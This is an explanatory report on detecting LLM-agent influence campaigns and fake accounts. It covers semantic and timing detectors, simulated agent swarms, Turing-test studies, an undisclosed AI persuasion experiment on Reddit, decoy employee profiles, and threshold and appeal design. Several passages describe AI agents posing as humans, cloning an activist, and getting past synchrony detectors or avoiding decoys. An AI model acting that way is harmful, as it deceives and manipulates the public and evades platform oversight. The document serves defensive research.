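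Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is Meta's term for networks that work together to mislead people with false identities. Meta's rule against it depends on the deception, not on what the accounts post. In one case, a Russian campaign in the United States promoted genuine, accurate Reuters and Politico articles about a Russian official while hiding who was behind it. The rule therefore applies unchanged to LLM agents, even when everything they post is true. Meta has to establish deception as well as coordination.

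### When every account words the message differently

Pacheco and colleagues foresaw in 2020 that operators would use language models to paraphrase their messages. They compared hashtag sequences because they expected the hashtags to stay the same. *TeleTwin* has since tested what happens when the links and wording change as well. It added small groups of fake channels to real data from 195 Telegram channels about the wars in Gaza and Iran. Each fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four that pushed an invented story. A language model wrote nearly all of this content.

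The table shows how often each method ranked a random campaign channel above a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| What the method compared | Easier campaign | Harder campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 (copied posts) | 0.36–0.53 (reworded posts) |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 (within five minutes) | 0.42–0.54 (spread over six hours) |
| Similar words | 0.86–0.93 (reworded, with distinctive names) | 0.74–0.80 (no distinctive names) |
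| Similar meaning | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87–0.94 (one a day) |

The last method converts each post into numbers that represent its meaning, so a translation still matches the original. It detected every campaign that repeated its message four times a day, including those that mixed English and Russian. Operators can reword their posts at almost no cost, but to get one message across they have to keep expressing it.

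The method would help an analyst less than its scores of 0.87 and 0.94 suggest. At most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the quieter campaigns. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the method also had to flag 16.6% of the real channels. If all 195 real channels were active, that means flagging about 32 of them to catch eight fake ones.

Coordination is probably harder to detect in comments than in channel posts. IntelEye's agents replied to other people's posts, and replies to the same post often have similar meanings because they are about the same thing. These methods also need at least two accounts to compare, so they would not have detected the agent that cloned an Iranian activist and held private conversations from one account.

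Agents may also share a model, a timetable or a set of instructions. A classifier in the same study could usually tell model-written posts from real posts by the same channels, with a score of 0.96 on the same scale. Genuine posts from an earlier period scored 0.66, so part of the difference was due to when the posts were written. A shared writing style might link an operator's accounts, but it would also link them to everyone who writes with the same model. A shared device or registration pattern is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the text.

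### Forecasts and evidence in the AI-swarm paper

In a 2026 *Science* paper on AI swarms, Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to get past detectors that look for synchrony. A swarm's accounts would have realistic photographs, varied slang and irregular posting rhythms. One operator could run thousands of personas, test millions of small changes to a message and quickly spread the successful versions. Accounts that stayed in communities for a long time could create the impression that people on opposing sides agree.

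All of this is a forecast, and the paper labels its predictions about harm to democracy as conditional. It offers evidence about the parts of a swarm but not about a working swarm. In laboratory studies, language models changed people's deep-seated beliefs. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A network of pro-Kremlin websites seems to publish mainly so that AI developers will collect its articles as training data. The paper also cites evidence that should temper the alarm, from the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation. In that operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI can overcome the limits of an operation run by people, which is plausible but untested.

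The *TeleTwin* results support the forecast about synchrony, but they don't show that swarms are undetectable in general, since comparing meaning still caught the louder campaigns. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, which shares two authors with the *Science* paper, predicts that mixed operations will come first. In these operations, people would supply local knowledge and judgement while models supplied volume and translation, and group detection can handle that combination.

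### Simulated agents that coordinate

Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing detectors on simulated swarms, since defenders can't see how a real swarm makes decisions. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a small swarm in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. Ten agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 agents that played ordinary users, half of which opposed the candidate. All 50 agents ran on the model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers ran each of three set-ups three times, for 50 rounds each time.

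In the first setup, the ten agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed strategies, and a separate agent picked the five best.

| | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reposts that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
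| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Agents that knew their teammates became about as close-knit as agents that planned together. Orlando and colleagues conclude that coordination can arise without a central planner, so an investigator may find a coordinated group with no chain of commands. The first column is more interesting for detection because agents that shared only a goal already wrote and reposted much more alike than ordinary agents did.

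The contrast probably makes detection look easier than it would be in practice. The ten agents had one candidate and one hashtag to promote, while the ordinary agents had varied profiles and two opposing camps, so any group of real supporters might also have looked unusually alike. The simulation also chose actions partly at random, which makes it a poor guide to the timing of real agents. The claim that the agents received no guidelines for coordinating needs qualifying because, according to the paper's appendix, the second set-up added "explicit instructions for coordination" to the prompt.

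*IO Factory* simulates a much larger campaign, with up to 100,000 agents. A hidden manager reads summaries of the campaign's progress and sends instructions to the agents that post. The study measures how far the campaign moves the simulated audience's beliefs, but does not test whether a detector could find the campaign. It shows that software can run a centrally directed campaign at that scale in a simulation, but provides little evidence about persuasion or detection on a real platform.

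*TeleTwin* found a more basic problem with testing detectors in simulation. It moved the campaigns from real data into a simulation where a model also wrote the ordinary channels, and the score of a detector that compares meaning fell from 1.00 to about 0.6. Part of the drop came from the campaign channels publishing more cover posts in the simulation, but the main reason was that the simulated ordinary channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as the real ones did. A detector that fails in a simulation may therefore work on a real platform. However, real channels could also become more alike as more people write with the same few models.

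### Campaigns, movements and fans

The most serious error is mistaking people who really agree with each other for a fake campaign. Activists agree on a hashtag and a time, and fans repost everything their favourite singer publishes. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that viral trends and memes also make people act alike without any plan. A share button on a news site can produce hundreds of identical posts.

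The largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found by hashtags on 22 October 2018 consisted of 404 accounts that had all posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. The posts were automated and coordinated, but the users had presumably chosen to install the app. Similarly, in Rome, only half of the roughly 1,980 accounts that retweeted the candidate were bots, and many of the others were probably supporters.

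These mistakes affect some communities more than others. In *TeleTwin*'s hardest test, the method that compared meaning wrongly flagged 30% of the "alternative geopolitics" channels, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. During the war with Iran, the method that compared words wrongly flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. There were only eight Israeli channels, so the exact rates are uncertain. But channels that relay the same news agencies or official statements will look coordinated, and an investigator should check the errors for each community separately. A successful campaign can also lead to false flags, because the people it persuades start to repeat its message. In the simulation, some of the ordinary channels that had picked up the invented story were flagged.

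Comparison accounts are one of the best safeguards. The investigator finds ordinary users who care about the same subject, were active on the same days and post about as often, and checks whether they look just as coordinated. Earlier work had suggested that different states were coordinating their operations on Twitter. Iannucci and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pantè and others in which the statistical evidence for this disappeared once the researchers included ordinary accounts.

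A trace is also more useful if innocent people seldom share it. Taking turns using one username is therefore better evidence than reposting the same speech, which many supporters do. Requiring several kinds of match reduces accidental matches, but it can miss operations in which some accounts write posts and others only repost them.

Once accounts are known to be coordinated, investigators still have to find out whether they are deceptive. Activists can usually point to a public call to action, an organisation or a group chat that explains why they all posted at the same time. Fake accounts more often have stolen photographs, invented employers or a login history that doesn't match the city in their profile. A false name is not enough evidence of deception, since a dissident may need one. Outside researchers can rarely see the login history, so they should usually report that a group is coordinated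 and leave open whether its members are fake.

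## Using reports from users and decoy profiles

When a fake account writes privately to one employee, the platform may have nothing to compare it to, and the employee may be the only one able to notice anything odd. In the 2011 Facebook trial, bots were apparently blocked only because people they had contacted complained. A company can also set up decoy profiles of invented employees, so that some of the messages reach defenders, who can then examine whoever sent them.

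### What a user report records

User reports have never been good evidence that an account is fake, as Tuenti's staff found. But the people who complained about the 2011 bots marked them as spam, which someone may do just because a stranger's request is unwelcome, without recognising a bot. LLM agents that approach strangers will annoy some of them too, so such reports should keep arriving whatever model the operator uses.

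Reports that depend on a user realising that an account is run by software are more doubtful. Even before ChatGPT, the profile alone was little help. In *Are Deep Learning-Generated Social Media Profiles Indistinguishable from Real Profiles?* (2022), participants labelled 80% of the genuine profiles correctly but only 18% of the generated ones. They judged about four-fifths of both kinds to be real, so they were not telling them apart. A conversation might give people more evidence.

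### People and bots on a private Mastodon server

In *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) let people and bots discuss politics on a private server running Mastodon, a social network that anyone can host. The experiment had 36 human participants and 30 bots, made by running ten personas on each of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat. According to the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*, it had three rounds of four days, with one model per round. The participants knew that both people and bots were present, but not how many of each. After every round they judged which accounts were bots, and 42% of their judgements were correct, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

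The choice of persona affected the results much more than the choice of model. Brenner had expected Llama 2 to do worse because it was smaller, but found it "fairly indistinguishable" in casual chat. This matters because anyone can download and modify Llama 2.

The human participants also played assigned personas, which the researchers had written in the same way as the bots' instructions. Ordinary users, who talk about their own lives, might be easier for judges to recognise as human.

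In a follow-up study, *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) showed posts from the experiment to 1,095 other people. Each saw two threads with five replies and clicked on the replies they thought came from bots. Again, 42% of the verdicts were correct. That figure is hard to interpret by itself because the survey counted every unclicked reply as a verdict of "human", so someone who clicked on few replies would score badly in a thread full of bots.

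Participants mistook bots for people in 49% of the verdicts, which leaves 9% for people mistaken for bots. This treats the 49% as a share of all verdicts, the only reading that fits the paper's remark that participants tended to answer "human". If 70% of the replies came from bots, participants flagged 30% of the bots' replies and 30% of the people's. With any other mix, they flagged a larger share of people's replies than of bots' replies. The perfect scores also look like guesswork. Fifty-four participants got every reply right in one thread and two did so in both, while coin tosses would have produced about 66 participants with one perfect thread and one with two.

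### The Turing tests

In a Turing test, a person chats by text with hidden partners and tries to tell human from machine. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, used the version in which an interrogator talks to a person and a model at the same time and decides which is the person. Nearly 500 people took part, some of them students at the University of California San Diego and the rest recruited online. The interrogators knew one partner was an AI, according to the university's article *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. They had five minutes, or 15 in a replication.

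| Partner | Share of games in which interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a specific person | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, told to play a specific person | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

ELIZA follows fixed rules, so its row is the closest the table comes to comparing scripted bots with language models in conversation. Good instructions made as much difference as the choice of model. An operator who passes an agent off as a person will write such instructions, so the upper rows are the relevant ones for a defender.

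Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they must have noticed a difference between it and the real people. Otherwise they would have chosen each about half the time, so they evidently had the wrong idea of how a person sounds.

An employee is in a harder position than these interrogators, who expected a machine and had a real person to compare it with. She has one conversation and usually no reason for suspicion. Asking about details that colleagues share may help her. The San Diego students did slightly better than the online participants, possibly because they could ask about campus details that they shared with the human partner. However, an agent that has researched the firm could know some of the details that colleagues share.

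### Tests with newer models

The clearest evidence of change over time comes from Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*. They showed 3,824 people pairs of answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a model, and asked them to pick out one or the other. People chose correctly in roughly 71% to 83% of pairs when the model was GPT-4, but only 55% to 71% when it was GPT-5. (The ranges cover two versions of the task and two ways of converting the researchers' measure into percentages.)

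GPT-5 did much better as a judge, with roughly 84% to 93% accuracy. A simple statistical model using features such as typing errors and punctuation was right about 92.5% of the time. So the answers still contained clues that people failed to use. These were answers to set questions rather than social media posts, and the clues may change with the next model, but the trend is a problem for any defence that relies on people recognising AI text by how it sounds.

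Other tests used different settings. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) ran a Turing test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for a model. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to find the human conversation among Reddit-style discussions, and *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested speech. *Who are you?* (2026) summarises an earlier online game with more than 1.5 million players.

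| Source | What people judged | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| *Who are you?* | Two-minute chats in which the partner was a bot | 60% |
| *The Collective Turing Test* | Discussions with several users | 61% |
| *Cultural Competence in Context* | Chats in Finnish | 47%, with 8% undecided |
| *Human or Machine?* | Spoken dialogues | 73% |

The Finnish result comes from 36 games. Judges were right in 17 of the 33 games they decided, which is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 67%. In the Reddit-style test, people complained that the generated conversations were too polite and had no slang, but longer conversations were no easier to judge. In early 2026, speech was still easier to judge than text. On speech, the AI judges did worse than people, and the best scored 63%.

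Surfshark ran a game that gave 710 visitors to a design exhibition in Milan two minutes to find ten bot comments. They found 58% of them, but 34% of their accusations were against real people. They caught 71% of the bots in a debate on data centres but 49% in one on women's rights. Surfshark's business benefits if people worry about bots, and its article doesn't give the number of human comments, so readers can't compare the results with random guessing. *SNS AI 봇, 친근할수록 더 못 알아본다* (김, 2026), a Korean newspaper article, reports a later analysis of 1,722 players, who caught 50.2% of hostile bots but 38% of friendly ones. If the same is true outside the game, defenders have a problem, because a bot used to befriend an employee will be friendly.

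### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

All of these participants knew they were looking for machines. Researchers at the University of Zurich instead posted AI-written arguments to unsuspecting users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the team posted from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025, and a researcher reviewed each comment before it went out. The experiment therefore did not test autonomous agents.

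The researchers' 1,783 comments received 137 "deltas", the mark a poster gives to a comment that changed their view, according to The Decoder. That is about one delta for every 13 comments. According to Dataconomy's *O experimento do Reddit que expôs o poder silencioso da IA* (2025), the researchers replied in more than a thousand discussions and analysed almost 500 after removing deleted ones. They assigned each comment to one of three treatments. In one, the model received only the post it was answering. In another, it also received guesses about the poster's age, sex and politics. Comparisons with the forum's human commenters are less rigorous than comparisons between treatments, because nobody assigned those people to posts.

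The experiment measured persuasion and provides much less evidence about whether members recognized the AI. A poster can give a delta to a good argument without wondering who wrote it. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI, so members had some reason to assume they were talking to people, but the number of deltas doesn't show how many had doubts.

Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. The invented identities made this worse. They included a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Members who replied with their own experiences were confiding in someone who did not exist. The moderators also disputed that the study was necessary. They pointed out that OpenAI had used data from the same forum without experimenting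 on people who had not consented, as Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports. Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist, argued in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* that participants provide a service and must hear about the risks, even low ones.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but maintained, in a reply quoted by the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2025), that the subject was important enough to justify it. Their abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), cites experts' warnings that malicious actors could use such models to manipulate public opinion. They also said they had ethics approval. But a university spokesperson told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that the ethics committee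 had called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, though its advice was not binding. The principal investigator received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), and the team decided not to publish.

The researchers have a point about realism, since people who know they are in a test behave differently. But a realistic test doesn't require someone to pose as a rape survivor, and defenders can't learn from a study of persuasion whether anyone would have reported the accounts.

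### Watching employees, and inventing them

Decoy profiles can help investigators find suspicious accounts even when an AI agent writes as fluently as a person. An invented employee has no friends, customers or old classmates, so any account that contacts one is worth checking.

The idea came from the same Ben-Gurion University group that had sent socialbots into companies. Its early work relied on the profiles of real employees. In *Anti-Reconnaissance Tools*, Paradise, Puzis and Shabtai (2014) looked for socialbots that connect to an organisation's members to gather information about it. The organisation would select some staff profiles and inspect the friend requests they received, for example by checking the sender's stated workplace.

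If a company watches a share *m* of its staff, chosen at random, and a socialbot approaches *k* employees without knowing which, the chance that it contacts at least one watched profile is about

1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*.

If 5% of staff are monitored, the chance that at least one request reaches a monitored employee is 64% after 20 requests and 92% after 50. An operator who targets only two or three people would probably avoid detection.

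In *Hunting organization-targeted socialbots*, Paradise, Shabtai and Puzis (2015) simulated socialbot attacks on organisations that monitor some of their employees' profiles, using data on 50 organisations from each of three social networks. Attackers who choose the people most likely to accept a friend request tend to approach employees with many friends, so the best defence against them was to watch well-connected staff. That defence fails once attackers know about it and pick other people. Choosing whom to watch at random worked best against attackers who knew each employee's chance of being watched. Monitoring only slowed down attackers who deliberately avoided the watched profiles.

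Watching real employees is intrusive and may be illegal, and popular employees receive many innocent requests. Decoys avoid both problems, but there will never be many of them. If a firm of 10,000 had seven decoys, a bot that approached 50 people there at random would have only about a 3% chance of approaching a decoy. Decoys are therefore useful only if bots are much more likely to approach them than to approach the average employee.

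### Seven invented employees

In *Creation and Management of Social Network Honeypots for Detecting Targeted Cyber Attacks* (2017), Paradise, Shabtai and colleagues ran up to seven decoys with a large European company for eight months. Each decoy had a profile on both LinkedIn and Xing and a company email address.

The company supplied the decoys' names and locations. The researchers gave each decoy a job likely to interest an attacker, and a plausible age, education and career based on real employees in similar posts. A few employees who knew about the trial connected to the decoys first. The decoys then approached popular outsiders and finally ordinary employees, much as the group's attacking bots had done. About 70% of the employees they approached accepted. Neither network blocked any decoys, probably because they sent few requests and had real colleagues as contacts.

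Ordinary employees noticed more. Two wrote that they could not find the sender in the company's address book, and one asked the personnel department. An internal investigation followed, and after five months the company asked the researchers to stop approaching staff. The same check had exposed socialbots on Xing in the earlier trials. The researchers recommend entering decoys in the address book and telling the personnel department about them.

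The decoys accepted every incoming request, and the researchers then investigated the senders. They excluded highly connected profiles and people they already knew about, including employees, whose identity the company confirmed. Excluding highly connected profiles looks risky today, because operators can buy accounts that already have many contacts.

For everyone else, the researchers looked for evidence that the person existed outside the network by checking the stated employer's address book and other social networks. They treated a person as suspicious if they found no trace of them online. They also suspected anyone who failed these checks and whose details appeared on more than 20 websites, since an attacker might choose a common name to make checking harder. The second rule would also catch real people with common names. The researchers then wrote to the suspicious senders to see how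 they would respond.

Solid evidence supported 20 of the 28 cases that needed this closer look. The paper calls all 28 "requests", but they seem to be senders. The other eight senders had made 14 requests.

| Suspicious senders | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| 3 | They asked about jobs and sent CVs; one file contained system calls that don't belong in a PDF |
| 2 | Their profiles stayed empty and had no contacts |
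| 2 | Online searches linked them to spam, and one replied with a known scam message |
| 1 | It approached all seven decoys on one day, with a photograph from a photo-editing website |

The researchers could not confirm that any of these was an attack on the company. They suggest that the trial was too short and too small. Halting the requests probably also reduced the chance of finding an attack. Most of the suspicious accounts were crude, and without figures for real employees, it isn't clear that decoys attract more of them. The trial does show that decoys can survive and draw contact, and that one security team can manage the checking, but it is still unknown whether decoys can catch a careful operator.

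The email the decoys received was weaker evidence. The decoys got 21 suspicious messages, but none was aimed at them personally, and one address received five before the decoy's profile existed.

Decoys also deceive people. The outsiders who accepted their requests had not agreed to help the company, and the researchers acknowledge that invented profiles may break a network's terms. They recorded only whether people accepted, hid the decoys' contact lists from outsiders and deleted the profiles afterwards. A company could limit the harm by having its decoys wait for requests instead of sending them. Some of the last four decoys received suspicious requests even though none of the four had approached ordinary employees.

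### When an agent meets a decoy

Nobody appears to have published a trial of decoy profiles against LLM agents on a social network. An agent that picks targets by job title and connections should find decoys as readily as a scripted bot would. The strongest signal in the earlier trial was one stranger approaching seven invented people on the same day, which doesn't depend on how well the stranger writes.

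But an agent can examine a profile before making contact. If it searched for evidence of the person elsewhere on the internet, as the researchers did with the profiles they suspected, it would find little for a decoy, whose employee was invented. Three of the decoys also had no photograph.

Plenty of real employees have left little trace online, so an agent that avoids such profiles loses many of its targets. Avoidance also slowed attackers down in the 2015 simulations. An agent can't see the company's internal address book, so it can't make the check that defeated both the socialbots and the decoys.

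Defenders can also automate their decoys. In *Generation of Automatic and Realistic Artificial Profiles*, Paradise, Cohen and colleagues (2018) were already working on producing decoys with software, and a language model could keep up a decoy's posts and replies for very little money. Defenders could then afford longer conversations with suspicious contacts, and agents reveal more in conversation than scripted bots did.

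Security researchers have used replies this way on decoy servers set up to attract hackers. The servers present text that a language model tends to act on and an ordinary script ignores. The researchers also measure how quickly the intruder responds. On a social network, the results would be harder to interpret, because a real job applicant who uses an AI assistant to answer messages might react as an agent does.

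### When staff report an unknown contact

The security team should begin by asking whether the sender's claims are true. Asking whether the messages sound like a machine's is less useful, because people judge this badly and a human fraudster would pass.

Until the team knows, the employee should leave the request unanswered, keep the messages and the profile's address, and open no links or files. If she has already accepted, she should tell the team immediately. Employees are more likely to do this if nobody gets into trouble for it. The team should then find out what the account could see, what she told it, and which colleagues are also connected to it.

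Someone who claims to be a colleague should be in the staff directory. If the sender claims to work elsewhere, the team can ask that employer, using contact details from the employer's website, not the profile. If the sender claims to be a friend, the employee should contact the friend through a channel they already use, because the account may be a copy with the friend's real name and history. Calling a number supplied by the sender is a poor substitute, because people misjudged about a quarter of the spoken dialogues in *Human or Machine?*.

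The team should also ask whether the same profile has approached other employees or any decoys. A profile that contacts several people with access to the same system is more worrying than one that sends a single request, although a recruiter may do the same. The team should scan any file for malware and scan it again some weeks later, because scanners can miss a new attack. Paradise and colleagues built repeat scans into their system for monitoring decoys' email.

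If the claims are false, the company should report the account to the platform, along with all the approaches it knows about, so that the platform can look for related accounts in its own records. If nobody can confirm or refute the claims, the team should record the contact as unverified rather than fake. Most of the strangers Paradise and colleagues investigated were real, and a genuine job applicant loses little if the employee directs him to the company's recruitment page.

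## Setting a threshold and verifying flagged accounts

A security team can investigate one account by hand, but a platform with millions of accounts needs a threshold above which a detector's score counts as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real people.

### One million accounts

Suppose that 1% of a million accounts are fake. A detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real people, which is its false positive rate. It finds 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes, but it also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 people. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are fake, is 9,500 out of 59,000, or 16%.

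In general, if *b* is the base rate (the share of all accounts that are fake), *c* the share of fakes that the detector catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The next table keeps *c* at 95% and changes the other two numbers.

| Base rate | False positive rate | Fakes caught | People flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
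| 1% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 5% | 5% | 47,500 | 47,500 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |

A stricter threshold normally also catches fewer fakes, but when fakes are rare this doesn't lower precision much, because precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. If the detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% caught only half of the fakes, its precision would still be 83%.

A detector that does very well in laboratory tests can therefore wrongly flag many real people on a live network. The Renren rule caught 98.7% of Sybils and flagged 0.5% of normal users. If 1% of accounts were Sybils, 67% of the accounts it flagged would be Sybils. TRACE-Bot correctly classified 98.5% of the accounts in one dataset. If it made mistakes equally often on bots and people, and 1% of accounts were bots, about 40% of the accounts it flagged would be bots.

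### Politicians who looked like bots

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts. About half were easy for a person to classify: the accounts of 1,018 members of the German parliament and the US Congress, and 955 bots, many of them from a public catalogue of Twitter bots. The rest came from a collection of people and bots that Botometer's makers had labelled. From March to June 2019, a script requested every account's score daily, producing about 375,000 scores.

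The researchers then weighted the data so that 15% of accounts were bots, an estimate for Twitter at the time. They used a threshold of 0.76, as in an earlier study of German parties' followers. Of the accounts that scored above it, 59% were bots, and Botometer missed about 80% of all the bots. For the German politicians and the catalogue's bots, only 24% of the accounts above the threshold were bots. On the full data, Botometer gave a random bot a higher score than a random person 85% of the time, but that measure stays the same however rare bots are, so it didn't show how many flags were false.

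The 59% precision also depends on the assumption that 15% of accounts were bots. The published figures imply that Botometer flagged about 2.4% of the people in the full data. If only 1% of accounts had been bots, its precision would have been about 8%. It flagged about 5% of the German politicians. The earlier study had counted 9.9% of the parties' followers as bots, and if Botometer flagged ordinary Germans at the same rate as their politicians, mistakes could account for about half of that figure.

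Botometer's makers replied that some of the politicians might have partly automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who scored above the threshold and found one such case, a woman whose Facebook posts also appeared on Twitter automatically. Most of the others had hardly used their accounts. The study is weaker evidence of how many disguised bots Botometer missed, because most bots in the catalogue openly identified themselves as bots and may have looked unlike those Botometer was trained on. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also acknowledge that the next version of Botometer performed better.

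The scores were unstable too. Over the three months, 27% of the catalogue's bots and 7.4% of the German politicians were above the threshold on some days and below it on others. A platform that removed every account the first time it exceeded the threshold would have removed at least 7.4% of these politicians. Averaging scores over several weeks reduces this problem but gives fake accounts more time to act.

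### What agents make harder

Confirming a low false positive rate requires testing many real people. If a detector flags none of *n* people in a test, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), so showing that the rate is below 0.1% requires testing about 3,000 people and flagging none. The *FP-Agent* study of typing and scrolling had 56 students, so even flagging none of them would be compatible with a false positive rate of 5%.

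Confirmed agents are harder to find than people. Wang and colleagues rejected most public Twitter collections because they contain older kinds of bots, which left only fox8 and the simulated accounts of BotSim-24. Neither includes careful agents on real platforms, so nobody can say with much confidence what share of such agents a detector catches.

The labelled examples also go out of date because developers release new models every few months, so a detector may have to classify accounts run by a new model before anyone has labelled any.

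Real people who write or edit their posts with a language model are probably the largest source of new mistakes. If 10% of the 990,000 people in the example do this and a text detector flags 80% of them, that produces 79,200 false flags. Even if the detector flags no other real people and still catches 9,500 fakes, its precision is at most 11%. A better text detector could make this worse, because it would recognise AI-assisted posts more reliably. The people it flagged would probably include many who write in a second language. Slashdot reports that Reddit allows AI-written posts and comments, so these people would have broken no sitewide rule there, though moderators may set stricter rules for their own communities.

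Other accounts really are automated but deceive nobody. DiResta's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* describes an agent that answered in a group chat through its owner's WhatsApp account. When someone asked, it promptly said it was a bot, and the moderator removed it and made the group humans-only. The moderator was entitled to do that, but the agent wasn't posing as a person, at least after it answered. A detector that counts every agent as a fake will penalize people who use one openly, and its test results will depend on how the testers labelled such accounts.

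### A test worth trusting

Testers should first decide whether the labels mean that an account is automated, deceptive or one of many run by the same operator. They should then choose a detector and threshold, and leave both unchanged while testing them on accounts collected later. If they keep adjusting the threshold after seeing the results, the test no longer predicts how well the detector will work on new accounts.

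The test should also include operators and language models absent from the training data. The TRACE-Bot study instead split its data at random. To test how a detector handles a new model, researchers can leave out every account that ran on one model, train on the rest, test on the accounts left out, and repeat this for each model. The real people in the test should come from the same months and communities as the fakes, because if their data is older, the detector can tell the two groups apart by date.

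The accounts used to test a detector must include difficult cases in realistic numbers. A platform could ask volunteers who write with AI to let it score their accounts, and could include declared agents, activists who post together and people who rarely post. It should report results separately for each language and group of users. If 2% of users write in a particular language and the detector wrongly flags 4% of them, they add only 0.08 percentage points to the overall false positive rate, so an overall rate of 0.1% could hide a serious problem for that group.

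Finally, people need to check a random sample of the flagged accounts by hand to estimate precision, the share of flagged accounts that are actually bots. If precision is near 50%, a sample of 400 accounts gives an estimate accurate to about five percentage points. For studies that report how many bots there are, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend checking every flagged account, or a random sample if there are too many to check. They also recommend measuring how much reviewers agree beyond chance. Two reviewers who each called 90% of accounts human at random would still agree 82% of the time.

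Reviewers shouldn't see the detector's score, and they need evidence that the detector did not use. Rereading the posts is not enough, because people are bad at recognising AI text. An employer's staff directory, the login history or a reply through another channel would be more useful.

Missed fakes are much harder to count. In the example with 59,000 flagged accounts, 500 fakes remain among the other 941,000, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged accounts would probably contain none. Testers can learn more from fakes found in other ways, such as those that contacted decoy profiles or a model developer reported. Even these are not a fair sample of all fakes, because each method finds some kinds more easily than others.

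### How much evidence each response needs

A platform can limit a flagged account's reach, ask its user to pass a check, label the account or remove it. These responses harm real people to very different degrees.

| Response | Harm to a real person | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced reach | Fewer people see their posts or requests | They may never find out, so they can't appeal |
| Challenge | A short delay, unless they can't complete it | Operators can pay people to complete it |
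| Label | Other users distrust them | Fakes without a label may look more trustworthy |
| Removal | They lose contacts, messages and perhaps income | The operator can open or buy another account |

Let *h* be the harm of acting against a real person and *g* the benefit of stopping a fake. Acting does more good than harm when the chance that an account is fake is greater than

*h* / (*h* + *g*).

If removing a real person does 20 times as much harm as removing a fake does good, the platform should be at least 95% sure that an account is fake before removing it. If challenging a real person does only a tenth as much harm as stopping a fake does good, 9% is enough for a challenge. The group with a precision of 16% would then justify a challenge but fall far short of justifying removal. However, the 16% is an average, and accounts just above the threshold are less likely to be fake, so the platform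 should set its threshold by the probability that those accounts are fake.

The calculation also assumes that every fake fails the challenge. If half of them pass, the challenge does half as much good, and the platform needs to be 17% sure that an account is fake before challenging it. How low the threshold should be therefore depends on what share of fakes the challenge catches.

Suppose the platform challenges all 59,000 flagged accounts, and 98% of the people pass but only 20% of the fakes do. Of the 8,590 accounts that fail, 88% are fake, and a team could review them before removing any. But if operators hire people to take the challenge and 80% of the fakes pass, only 1,900 fakes fail, along with the same 990 people. The share of failing accounts that are fake drops to 66%. Another 7,600 fakes are now recorded as having passed, so the platform shouldn't treat a pass as permanent proof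 that an account is human.

Limiting how many contact requests an account can send to strangers is a good early response to suspected infiltration, because most people send few and would hardly notice the limit. An automation label suits accounts that declare their automation better than accounts a detector only suspects, because a mistaken label is a false public accusation.

Anyone who loses an account needs a way to appeal to a person who can consider new evidence. Meanwhile, the platform should keep the account's contacts and messages so it can restore them. Reviewers shouldn't favor well-written appeals, since an agent can write one too. The platform still needs random checks, because some people never appeal, which makes the number of successful appeals a poor measure of mistakes.

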